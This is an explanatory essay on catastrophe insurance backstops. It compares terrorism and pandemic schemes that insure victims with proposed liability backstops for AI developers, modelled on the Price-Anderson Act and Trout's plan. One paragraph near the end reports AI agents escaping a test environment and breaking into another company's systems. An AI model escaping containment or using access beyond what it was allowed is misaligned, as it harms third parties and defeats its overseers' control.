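# Catastrophe backstops that insure victims and backstops that insure AI developers: moral hazard, premiums and discipline

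## First-party cover, liability cover and government backstops

Insurance shifts the cost of an uncertain loss from one party to another in return for a payment in advance. Private insurers routinely cover house fires, car crashes and ordinary lawsuits. They have at times offered little or no cover for a few dangers, including terrorism and nuclear accidents, and governments have promised to pay part of the loss. Such a promise is called a government backstop. Some backstops support the insurance of the people and businesses that suffer the loss. Others support the insurance of the company whose activity caused it, and most proposals for catastrophes involving artificial intelligence (AI) take that form. Who benefits from the public money, and how it affects safety, depends on whose insurance the backstop supports.

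### The basic terms

A small bakery supplies most of the examples.

First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses. If an oven explodes and burns down a bakery, the bakery's insurer pays to rebuild it. First-party insurance includes property cover and business-interruption cover. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, ties business-interruption cover to income lost after damage to a business's premises.

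Liability insurance, also called third-party insurance, covers what the policyholder must pay to others it has harmed. If the fire spreads to the florist next door and the florist sues, the bakery's liability insurer pays the damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to victims of wrongful injury.

The premium is the price of the policy, say $4,000 a year for the bakery. Part of it, the pure premium, equals the expected loss. If the bakery has a 1% chance each year of a $300,000 fire, its pure premium is $3,000. The other $1,000 pays for the insurer's expenses, capital and profit. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured party bears. For the bakery, this might be the first $5,000 of any fire loss.

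Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. A company that insures every bakery in one city pays a reinsurer to share the losses if the whole city burns. According to the NAIC, the reinsurer owes nothing until the insurer becomes liable under its own policy, a rule that matters when the reinsurer is the state.

A backstop is a government commitment to pay losses above what private insurers or an industry will carry, for instance all losses above $1 billion from an earthquake. The government can make this commitment to different parties. Trout notes that the US government has insured policyholders directly against floods, reinsured the insurers that sell terrorism cover, and indemnified (promised to reimburse) the holders of nuclear licences.

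Moral hazard is the reduced incentive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it, as when a baker with full cover puts off having the oven inspected. Economists use the term for this incentive, which affects honest people too, whereas the NAIC glossary attributes moral hazard to "personality characteristics".

Subrogation is the right of an insurer that has paid a victim to sue whoever caused the loss. For example, if a faulty oven burns down a bakery, the insurer that pays to rebuild it may sue the oven's maker.

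Premium incidence describes who bears the cost of a premium after prices, wages and profits have adjusted. If a bakery pays a $4,000 premium and then charges more for bread, its customers bear some of the cost.

A party is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages that a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard example: someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because he can lose only $30,000. Wealthy parties can be judgment-proof too. In Shavell's other example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, precisely because the utility itself can lose only $100 million. A judgment-proof party also has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought the full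 $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards liability that he would never have paid.

### One loss of $100 billion, followed twice

Suppose an AI company with $20 billion in assets sells software that runs industrial machinery, and a fault in the software wrecks the machines in 10,000 factories. Each factory loses $10 million in repairs and missed income, for a total of $100 billion. Assume the loss is divided the same way whether the factories or the AI company holds the insurance. The policyholders bear the first $1 billion, private insurers bear the next $10 billion, and the state pays the remaining $89 billion.

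In one version the factories claim on their own policies, and the state reinsures their insurers.

The factories claim on their own insurers, which in turn claim on the state. The state pays the insurers $89 billion, and the insurers add $10 billion of their own. The factories receive the combined $99 billion and bear the remaining $1 billion of losses themselves.

The AI company is not in this diagram. It started the chain of events, but the factories can be repaired without its money or cooperation. Nobody has to prove that it did something wrong, because a factory's insurer owes money as soon as a covered machine breaks.

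In the other version the factories sue the AI company, and the state reinsures the company's liability insurer.

The factories claim against the AI company, the company claims on its liability insurer, and the insurer claims on the state. The money returns along the same chain. The state pays the insurer $89 billion, the insurer adds $10 billion, and the AI company adds $1 billion, so the factories receive $100 billion.

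Here payment depends on fault. The liability insurer owes nothing until the company accepts a settlement or a court finds it liable, and the state, as reinsurer, owes nothing until the insurer has to pay. If the company persuades the court that the factories misused the software, the factories get nothing and the backstop stays unused.

The two arrangements are not equivalent, even though the state pays $89 billion under both. The difference is clear if the state is removed from the liability version. The company then pays its $1 billion, the insurer pays $10 billion, and the company owes the other $89 billion with only $19 billion left. It goes bankrupt, and the factories are left $70 billion short.

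| Who bears the $100 billion | Factories' own cover, with backstop | Company's liability cover, with backstop | Company's liability cover, no backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | $1 billion | nothing | $70 billion |
| AI company | nothing, unless someone sues | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Private insurers | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| The state | $89 billion | $89 billion | nothing |

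(The table leaves out premiums, legal costs and the company's other creditors.)

Of the $89 billion behind the liability policy, about $70 billion goes to factories that would otherwise have gone unpaid. The other $19 billion protects the owners of the company that caused the damage, cutting their worst-case loss from $20 billion to $1 billion.

The same sum placed behind the factories' policies does nothing for those owners. The backstop by itself leaves the company as exposed as before, because the legal claim against the company survives the payout. The factories' insurers can take up that claim through subrogation and pursue whatever the company has. Whether they would do so, and whether the state could share in what they recover, depends on the law and on the terms of the scheme.

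### Why governments step in

A private insurer can cover many small, unrelated risks with little capital. The conditions for a working market listed by NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, include many exposures, independence between them, and generally predictable losses. Catastrophes tend to meet none of these three conditions.

Insurers need much less capital when losses are independent. Suppose each of the 10,000 invented factories has a 1 per cent chance every year of a $10 million breakdown, independent of the others. About 100 factories will break down in a typical year, at a cost of $1 billion, and the total will vary little from year to year. A fund of roughly $1.3 billion would be enough in 199 years out of 200, the standard that European solvency rules set for insurers. Now suppose every factory runs the same software, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing everywhere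 at once. The average cost is still $1 billion a year, but there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion of claims in the other. To meet the same standard, insurers would have to hold the full $100 billion, and investors expect a return on that capital even in years without claims.

Insurers call this accumulation risk, and AI seems prone to it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three suppliers of underlying models account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect at one of them could affect many policyholders on the same day. Their rule of thumb is that private markets can hardly insure scenarios with losses above $50 billion.

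Large, correlated losses are even harder to insure when their likelihood is unknown. An insurer that cannot tell whether a disaster will happen once in fifty years or once in five thousand has no sound way to set a premium, and will often exclude the risk. Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nearly 150 insurers and reinsurers shared the losses, according to the Cato Institute's *Terrorism Insurance 2005*, and most reinsurers then cut their terrorism cover drastically or stopped selling it. Bank loans commonly required borrowers to hold cover they could no longer buy, and Trout and colleagues describe major construction projects halting and commercial aircraft staying on the ground as a result.

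Smetters (2005), in *Insuring Against Terrorism*, disputes that this was a failure of private markets. He argues that mostly unfettered insurance and capital markets could insure large terrorism losses, and blames tax, accounting and regulatory policies that make it costly for insurers to hold spare capital. He says government policy has also made it harder to sell these risks to investors as securities. If he is right, a backstop compensates for problems that other policies created. His objection is strong against the argument that the losses are too large for private markets, because the world's capital markets are much larger than its insurance industry. It seems weaker when nobody can estimate the probability of a loss, since investors will then charge heavily to cover it under any tax code.

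Governments also have a reason to act because they would probably end up paying anyway. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to disaster victims or to let a critical industry collapse. Businesses know this and may take less care, or buy less insurance, because they expect a rescue, a problem economists call charity hazard. A formal backstop at least allows the government to set terms and collect money beforehand. But Trout concedes in a footnote that a backstop has a limit, because governments are judgment-proof too when the risk is to human existence.

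### Three questions to ask of any scheme

1. Whose care does the scheme weaken?
2. Who finally pays?
3. Do the costs of the risk creator, meaning the party whose activity produces the danger, depend on how dangerous it is?

Moral hazard affects whichever party holds the policy. Factories with first-party cover may skimp on spare machines or install a software update without testing it, and an AI company with liability cover may test less before it ships. Trout argues that the problem is typically worse with liability insurance, because a victim with first-party cover still suffers the harms that money does not repair, and so keeps some reason to be careful. This argument is convincing for a person who might lose a leg, but less so for a factory, because an insurer can make good most of its losses, though customers who leave during the repairs may not come back. A backstop can also make insurers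 less careful, since an insurer that expects the state to pay most of the losses from a catastrophe has less reason to look hard at whom it covers. How much less careful each party becomes is a question for formal models.

With a 1 per cent yearly chance of the disaster, the expected cost of the $89 billion layer is $890 million a year, so a state that charges less than that is subsidising somebody. It is harder to work out who benefits. Factories may pass a charge on to their customers through higher prices. A charge on the AI company may reduce its shareholders' returns or its engineers' pay, or raise the price for customers who license the software. A subsidy can reach the same groups through lower prices, higher pay or higher returns.

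Suppose the AI company spends money on testing and halves its chance of failure, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year. Under a risk-priced premium, which depends on the danger each policyholder poses, its bill for the state's layer would drop from $890 million to $445 million, and the testing might well pay for itself. Under a flat fee, the company's bill would stay the same. If the factories hold the policies, better testing lowers the factories' expected losses, and the company gains only indirectly, because customers prefer software that is cheaper to insure or because insurers would otherwise sue. Risk pricing also requires someone who can tell a careful company from a careless one. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory liability cover tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care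 a party takes, and dilutes them when insurers cannot.

Terrorism is unusual because no scheme can charge the people who cause the harm a premium. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) note in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that damages are unlikely to deter terrorists, who seldom have enough assets within a court's reach. A government that backs the victims' insurers against terrorism therefore gives up very little influence over terrorists. By contrast, the design of a scheme can change the behaviour of an AI company with $20 billion, a legal department and a testing budget.

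The contrast between first-party and liability cover is one of degree. A standard US business owner's policy typically bundles property, liability and business-interruption cover, and the federal terrorism programme supports commercial liability policies as well as property ones. AI developers also buy both kinds of cover, since a failing system can destroy the developer's own data as well as a customer's. If the factory disaster really happened, some owners would claim on their own policies, others would sue the AI company, and the property insurers would sue it too to recover what they had paid. If the state had reinsured both the AI company's liability insurer and the factories' insurers, it could end up paying to defend a lawsuit brought to recover money the state itself had provided.

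## Terrorism and pandemic backstops cover those who suffer the loss

The US government has backed private terrorism insurance since 2002, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). Britain has done so since 1993 through a reinsurer called Pool Re. In 2020, US insurers and politicians proposed similar schemes for pandemics. All these schemes build on policies held by those who suffer the disaster, but TRIA also supports a large amount of liability insurance, so it is not purely a scheme for victims.

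### A claim under TRIA

Suppose a bomb destroys an office tower and the bakery on its ground floor.

The bakery can claim only if it chose terrorism cover when it bought its policy. TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from their cover for other losses. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the act does not fix a price for this cover or require anyone to buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) puts the share of policyholders with terrorism cover between about 60 and nearly 80 per cent, depending on the measure.

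If the bakery accepted the offer, it claims on its insurer as it would after an oven fire. The insurer pays the claim and then asks the Treasury to reimburse part of it, so the bakery never deals with the government.

The Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, then certify the attack as an act of terrorism, before the federal government pays anything. The act must be violent or dangerous, must generally cause damage inside the United States, and must be part of an effort to coerce civilians or influence the government. The Treasury Secretary cannot certify an attack that causes less than $5 million in property and casualty losses. Acts in a war declared by Congress qualify only for workers' compensation coverage.

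The motive requirement excludes accidents, however large, and probably most cybercrime. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the cyber incidents most US companies experience likely cannot be classified as terrorism.

The federal government also pays only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million in insured losses across the industry in a calendar year. If the only certified attack in a year causes $150 million of insured losses, a small insurer that bears most of them gets no federal help.

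Once losses pass $200 million, each insurer still bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. The Treasury pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that amount. Take an insurer that collected $5 billion in those premiums and now owes $3 billion in claims from the bombing:

- It bears the first $1 billion as its deductible.
- Of the remaining $2 billion, the Treasury pays $1.6 billion and the insurer pays $400 million.
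- The insurer's total cost is therefore $1.4 billion.

The programme also caps combined annual payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing for losses beyond the cap, and the Treasury may not pay for them, so policyholders bear them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with total losses above $240 billion, which would leave at least $140 billion outside the programme.

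Insurers pay nothing in advance for this federal cover, but the government must later recover some or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial policies.

Insurers' combined deductibles under TRIA would total about $65 billion for an attack in 2026, based on the $327 billion of premiums the Treasury counted in the covered lines in 2025. The attacks of September 11 cost insurers roughly $60 billion in current dollars. If a loss of that size fell on every insurer in proportion to its premiums, the Treasury would pay nothing. But real attacks hit some insurers much harder than others, and TRIA mainly protects an insurer that has too many policies in the area attacked.

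None of this has been tested in practice. The Congressional Research Service confirms that no Secretary has certified an attack and that the programme has made no payments. The programme expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it by seven years and to raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). On September 28 the Senate passed its own extension, to 2034. The two bills differ, so Congress still had to agree on one text, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026).

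### TRIA supports liability insurance too

TRIA applies to commercial property and casualty insurance. American insurers use "casualty" for a group of policies that are largely liability cover and workers' compensation. The U.S. Department of the Treasury breaks down the covered premiums by line of insurance, and grouping those lines by whose loss they pay for gives a surprising result.

| Kind of cover | Premiums in 2025 | Share |
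|---|---|---|
| Property and related cover: fire, allied lines, inland marine, boiler and machinery, and the non-liability part of commercial package policies | $105.0 billion | 36% |
| Liability: general and other liability, products liability, and the liability part of commercial package policies | $104.9 billion | 36% |
| Workers' compensation, including excess cover | $72.4 billion | 25% |
| Ocean marine and aircraft, which can include both property and liability cover | $7.4 billion | 3% |

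(The figures leave out foreign surplus-lines insurers and captives, the insurers that companies set up to insure themselves.)

Liability policies account for as much of the premium as property policies do. The premiums are for every danger covered, from burst pipes to slippery floors, so they show which kinds of insurance the programme supports but cannot be used to predict where the losses from a bombing would fall.

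Workers' compensation does not fit neatly into either category. The employer buys it and it pays injured employees, as liability insurance would, but the employees do not have to prove that the employer did anything wrong. It is also the line of insurance in which insurers can least easily avoid terrorism risk. State law requires it to cover terrorism, sets no limit on the total payment, and bars insurers from excluding the causes of loss that could injure thousands of people at once. An insurer that wants to avoid the risk of insuring workers in a crowded tower therefore has to decline to cover the employers there.

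TRIA's largest exclusions are homeowners', life and health insurance. If a terrorist bomb destroys a private house and kills its owner, the insurers of the house and of the owner's life pay without federal help. TRIA also excludes most professional liability insurance, which an architect or a software consultant buys to cover claims of faulty work.

An eligible policy does not guarantee payment either. The government reimburses an insurer only for what the insurer owes, and many commercial policies effectively exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological events. The Congressional Research Service describes these as the terrorist attacks most likely to cause large losses, so outside workers' compensation, the backstop may provide the least coverage for the worst attacks.

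TRIA's coverage of liability insurance makes it a little more like the proposals for AI. Suppose the tower's owner had left the garage unguarded and the families of people killed in the bombing sue, as victims sued property owners and airlines after September 11, 2001. The owner's liability insurer pays the damages, and the Treasury may reimburse most of that payment. Public money then protects someone whose negligence made the disaster worse. But the owner could only have made the bomb harder to place, whereas a backstop for an AI developer's liability would protect the company that made the dangerous product.

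### Pool Re

Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bomb in the City of London led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover for commercial property. Insurers own Pool Re and pay premiums into a fund that reimburses them for terrorism losses above their own retentions. If the fund runs out, the British Treasury lends it money, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for that guarantee. The scheme covers commercial property damage and business interruption but not general liability, which TRIA includes, so it is closer than TRIA to a pure first-party backstop. It also collects money before an attack, whereas the US government waits until afterwards.

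### The pandemic proposals of 2020

When governments closed businesses in the spring of 2020, many owners found that their business-interruption policies would not pay. Most required physical damage to the premises, and many excluded viruses by name. Three plans for the next pandemic followed, but Congress enacted none of them.

The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, a bill that Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced in May 2020, copied TRIA closely. Joining would have been voluntary, but insurers that joined would have had to offer pandemic cover in their business-interruption policies. Federal payments would have required a certified public health emergency and industry losses above $250 million. Each insurer would have borne a deductible of 5 per cent of its premiums, and the government would have paid 95 per cent of losses above it, with an annual cap of $750 billion. An insurer with $5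 billion in relevant premiums and $3 billion in claims would have borne about $390 million, compared with $1.4 billion under TRIA.

NAMIC and two other trade associations thought that private insurers should not carry any of the risk. Under their Business Continuity Protection Program, insurers would have sold the cover and the federal government would have paid all the claims. A business could have insured up to 80 per cent of its payroll and other operating expenses for three months. A presidential declaration of a viral emergency would have triggered payment, so adjusters would not have had to work out each business's losses.

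The insurer Chubb proposed a middle course. Small businesses would have received a preset sum soon after an official declaration, while larger ones would have bought policies from private insurers, with a federal reinsurer called Pandemic Re taking most of the risk. Chubb wanted insurers to keep a share of the losses in both parts of the plan.

All three plans made payment depend on an official declaration. When a bomb damages a bakery, the Treasury Secretary's later certification determines only who reimburses the insurer. In a pandemic, the government has much more influence over the loss itself. Fear of infection keeps customers away from a bakery, but a closure order can cut its sales to zero overnight, and officials choose how long the order lasts.

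A pandemic backstop could change how governments behave, as well as how policyholders do. In the United States, state governors and mayors issued most of the closure orders in 2020. With a federal backstop, a governor who closed every restaurant for another month would pass much of the bill to taxpayers in other states. That could make closures last too long, but it could also help if officials would otherwise reopen too early to keep local businesses from failing.

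### Who can respond to a price

In the factory example, the AI company could halve the state's expected bill by testing its software. Terrorism insurance has no policyholder in that position. The source of the risk, whether a terrorist or a virus, doesn't pay premiums, so any effect of pricing can only come through the people who might suffer the loss, their insurers, or the government.

Building owners can reduce their risk from terrorism by renting space away from an obvious target, putting barriers in front of the entrance, fitting windows that do not shatter, and rehearsing an evacuation. An insurer could reward each of these measures with a lower premium.

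In practice, a business would usually save very little on premiums by protecting itself against terrorism. The U.S. Department of the Treasury estimates that terrorism premiums have made up between one and two per cent of all premiums in the covered lines since 2003. A bakery that pays $4,000 a year would therefore save only $40 to $80, even if a steel barrier removed the danger completely and the insurer passed on the full saving. Insurers also provide 30 to 35 per cent of terrorism cover without a specific charge, so there is no terrorism premium to discount in those cases.

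Terrorism premiums can do little to make ordinary businesses safer, and cheaper terrorism insurance can do little to make them careless. The calculation may be different for the owner of a famous skyscraper, but that owner also has reasons to protect tenants that are unrelated to premiums.

In a pandemic, insurance can encourage precaution, the opposite of moral hazard. The most effective precaution a restaurant can take is often to close, and business-interruption insurance pays it for closing. An uninsured owner who cannot afford the rent has a strong reason to stay open despite an order to close. Cover could encourage some owners to stay shut longer than necessary, but it would also make it much easier to comply with a sensible order.

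### When precautions move the danger and when they share the protection

Moral hazard is harmful when people give up precautions that are worth more to society than they cost. Terrorism complicates this because terrorists choose their targets.

Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in 2005, in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, that an owner who protects a building may send attackers to a more vulnerable one. Suppose two towers each face a 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that would cost $100 million. The first owner can spend $600,000 a year on barriers that will send any attacker to the second tower, which removes an expected loss of $1 million a year. The second tower now faces a 2 per cent chance of attack, so its owner buys barriers as well. The towers are again equally attractive targets, and each faces the original 1 per cent risk even though the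 two owners together are spending $1.2 million a year.

Both owners are better off if subsidised insurance leads them to forgo barriers. Lakdawalla and Zanjani add that self-protection has a less tangible drawback. Visible caution can look like giving in to terrorists, which damages national prestige and so harms people who had no part in the decision. In their account, the government's subsidy is partly intended to discourage self-protection.

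The argument is strongest for visible measures that only redirect an attack. Barriers may also deter some attackers entirely, or make a bomb less deadly by keeping it away from the building. An evacuation plan saves lives without making neighboring buildings more attractive targets. A subsidy that discourages all of these precautions therefore does both good and harm, and the balance depends on how readily attackers switch targets.

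Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal had set out the opposite case in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Their main example is airline baggage. An airline that carefully screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. Each airline's neglect endangers the others and reduces the benefit they get from their own screening.

Two tenants in one tower may both go without guards even though both would gain if each hired one. Suppose each tenant without a guard has a 1 per cent yearly chance of letting in a bomb that would cost each of them $100 million. With no guards, each tenant faces roughly a 2 per cent chance of disaster, or an expected loss of about $2 million a year. If both hire guards, each pays $1.5 million to avoid that loss. But a tenant who hires a guard alone pays $1.5 million to reduce its expected loss by only about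 $1 million, because the other tenant could still let in a bomb, so neither hires one.

Here owners take too little care even without insurance, and subsidised cover that does not reward hiring guards makes this worse. An insurer that covered both tenants would have a reason to pay for guards, since one guard saves the tenants about $2 million together. If the tenants have separate insurers, each insurer gains only from its own client's saving and again has too little reason to pay for a guard.

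The harm done by a subsidy depends on how the danger spreads. Contagious disease is close to the case that Kunreuther and Heal describe, because a restaurant that improves its ventilation also protects the families and colleagues of its customers. Precautions against a virus do not divert it to a less protected target, and the same is true of a fault in widely used software. One careless factory may also pass bad data to its suppliers. Terrorism can involve both effects, since barriers around a tower may shift an attack across the street, while a guard at its door protects every tenant inside.

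### Insurers' care under TRIA

The stronger worry about moral hazard under TRIA concerns insurers, who decide how much terrorism exposure to accumulate in one district. The federal formula makes it cheaper to accumulate more.

This is because the deductible depends on an insurer's total premiums, regardless of where the insured buildings are. Suppose the insurer with $5 billion in premiums already covers $1 billion of property in one block of Manhattan. If an attack destroys the block, the whole loss falls within the insurer's deductible. Now the insurer agrees to cover another $1 billion in the same block. Without TRIA, its worst-case loss would double to $2 billion. With TRIA, it rises only to $1.2 billion, because the Treasury would pay $800 million of the added loss, as long as industry-wide losses pass the $200 million threshold and stay below the cap. The insurer pays nothing extra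 in advance for concentrating its policies this way.

A careful insurer that had spread the same buildings over several cities would probably never need the Treasury's money.

Congress has reduced this effect over time by making insurers keep more of the risk. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the deductible rose from 7 per cent of premiums in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2020. At these rates, the insurer in the example would keep the first $350 million of a loss in 2003 and the first $1 billion in 2020. Insurers told GAO that they considered the effect of each change in the programme and modified their strategies for limiting risk as needed. This suggests that the size of the retention influences how carefully insurers behave, as the theory predicts. But this is the insurers' own account, and "as needed" leaves unclear how much they changed their strategies, if at all.

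TRIA has never paid a claim, so there are no losses under the programme from which to judge whether insurers have become careless. The formula gives them a reason to concentrate their policies, but that does not prove that they have done so, or that insured businesses protect their buildings less, let alone that attacks have become more likely.

The programme does give insurers one regular reason to examine their exposure. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest participating insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, terrorists crash a cargo plane loaded with fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers must work out how much of the loss they would bear and how much the government would pay, and in doing so should notice if they have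 covered too many data centres in one county.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, and note that the whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Officials could use the estimates to identify losses too large for insurers to carry, but the estimates alone would not make anyone more careful. In the terrorism exercise, an outside contractor combines or anonymises insurers' answers before the Treasury sees them, and insurers pay nothing in advance for federal cover, even if they report a dangerous concentration of policies.

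## Proposals to backstop the liability of AI developers

The largest AI developers cannot buy nearly enough liability insurance to cover the claims they could face. Some industry officials have asked the US government for a liability backstop, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Researchers and insurers have drafted several designs, most of which copy parts of the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. The designs differ in how much the developer pays and whether it pays before or after a disaster.

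### The cover that developers can buy

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but with low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, also offers up to $50 million, and its competitor Armilla up to $25 million, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the specialist insurer Testudo, told the press that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

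OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It was considering insuring itself with part of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives. A captive can bring tax advantages, but the developer supplies its money, so it adds nothing to what victims could collect unless it buys reinsurance.

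When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any one insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as National Law Review reports. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly because a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later, so these warnings are weak evidence that insurers have turned Anthropic down.

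Insurers keep their limits low partly because they have no typical AI loss on which to base premiums. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while Google faced a $110 million defamation claim over false statements in its AI search summaries.

The claims now in court also differ from the catastrophes that a backstop would cover. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI lawsuits in the United States are concentrated on intellectual property. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. A federal layer that starts at tens of billions of dollars would not have covered any of that settlement.

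### Exclusions, and who loses cover because of them

Insurers are also preparing to remove AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which publishes standard policy wording, gave them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the requests they received, according to a news report that CSIS cites. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved.

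Insurers have withdrawn less cover than these numbers suggest. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG, which adopts the standard clauses automatically, says it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion. Most policies still neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that such policies cover over 90 per cent of insured AI risk.

The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but most backstop proposals concern the companies that develop it. If an insurer excludes AI from a bakery's policy, a backstop for the developer's liability helps the bakery only if it can win damages from the developer. The contract may prevent that. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

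Such a limit would drastically change the result for the 10,000 factories that lost $100 billion to faulty software. If each factory paid $100,000 a year for the software, the AI company would owe them at most $1 billion in total, so the state's layer, which began at $11 billion, would pay nothing. People who never signed the contract can still sue, and developers commonly promise to protect customers against copyright claims. For other losses, a developer backstop would do little for the developer's own customers unless Congress overrode such limits or customers negotiated better ones.

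In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the attack to compare the victim's insurance with that of the agents' operator. A victim's cyber policy typically pays for unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The operator's cyber policy, by contrast, may not cover an attack on somebody else, and its professional liability policy generally requires the claimant to show that the operator did something wrong.

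### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out, according to CSIS, that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

Recent products support them, as several insurers began selling explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents exceed their authority or give inaccurate answers, available from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

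Cyber insurance, however, took about twenty years to grow from a niche product to a standard one, and by then it collected several billion dollars a year in US premiums. A market of that size could pay for many wrong refunds and leaked files, but it would cover little of a $100 billion loss. Trout and colleagues are optimistic about ordinary AI risks and think insurers could offer businesses coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but even they expect the worst disasters to need special institutions and government money. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about most AI claims, but there would still be a case for a backstop for the largest ones.

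### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover commercial nuclear power at a price that electric utilities could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended to 2065. Trout and colleagues give rounded figures for the layers:

1. Private insurers cover the operator's liability for the first $500 million or so.
2. The nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion. It does so through retrospective assessments, charges that every operator must pay once an accident at one plant has used up the private cover. With roughly a hundred reactors in the country, the most that operators could owe is about $130 million per reactor.
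3. Above that, Trout and colleagues say, the government pays.

For large commercial reactors, the Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers. If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public. Payment from this last layer would therefore depend on a later vote by Congress.

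Suppose a reactor accident causes $5 billion of damage. Private insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of all the country's reactors, including those who had nothing to do with the accident, pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $45 million per reactor. If the damage is $20 billion, insurers and reactor owners together pay $13.5 billion, and Congress has to decide what to do about the remaining $6.5 billion.

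Price-Anderson is a closer model for AI developers than TRIA. It covers reactor operators, who can make accidents less likely. The charges that follow a large accident also fall on companies in the same industry, which gives each operator a reason to care how its rivals run their plants, though the good safety record of US reactors may have other causes. Under TRIA, the Treasury recovers its money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies in general, so businesses help to pay for attacks they could not have prevented.

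Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. The surcharges make that label a little too strong, but the insurers that benefit pay nothing in advance. The nuclear system, by contrast, has earned the government modest net revenue.

The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. As CSIS points out, a few companies run the reactors, one federal agency supervises them, and their locations are known. An accident at one plant is a single event in one place. Businesses across the economy have built AI models into millions of processes, with no shared regulator, and a defect in one model could cause losses in thousands of places at once. CSIS concludes that an AI version would need new ways to decide when a catastrophe has occurred and to divide the retention between developers and the businesses that use their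 models.

### Trout's plan to insure developers directly

In 2024, Trout proposed that the government insure AI developers. Any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join his AI Disaster Insurance Program and pay a fee for each training run. Developers would be strictly liable for disasters, so victims would not have to prove fault, and exclusively liable, so victims could not sue anyone else. In return, the government would pay for disasters that private insurers cannot cover.

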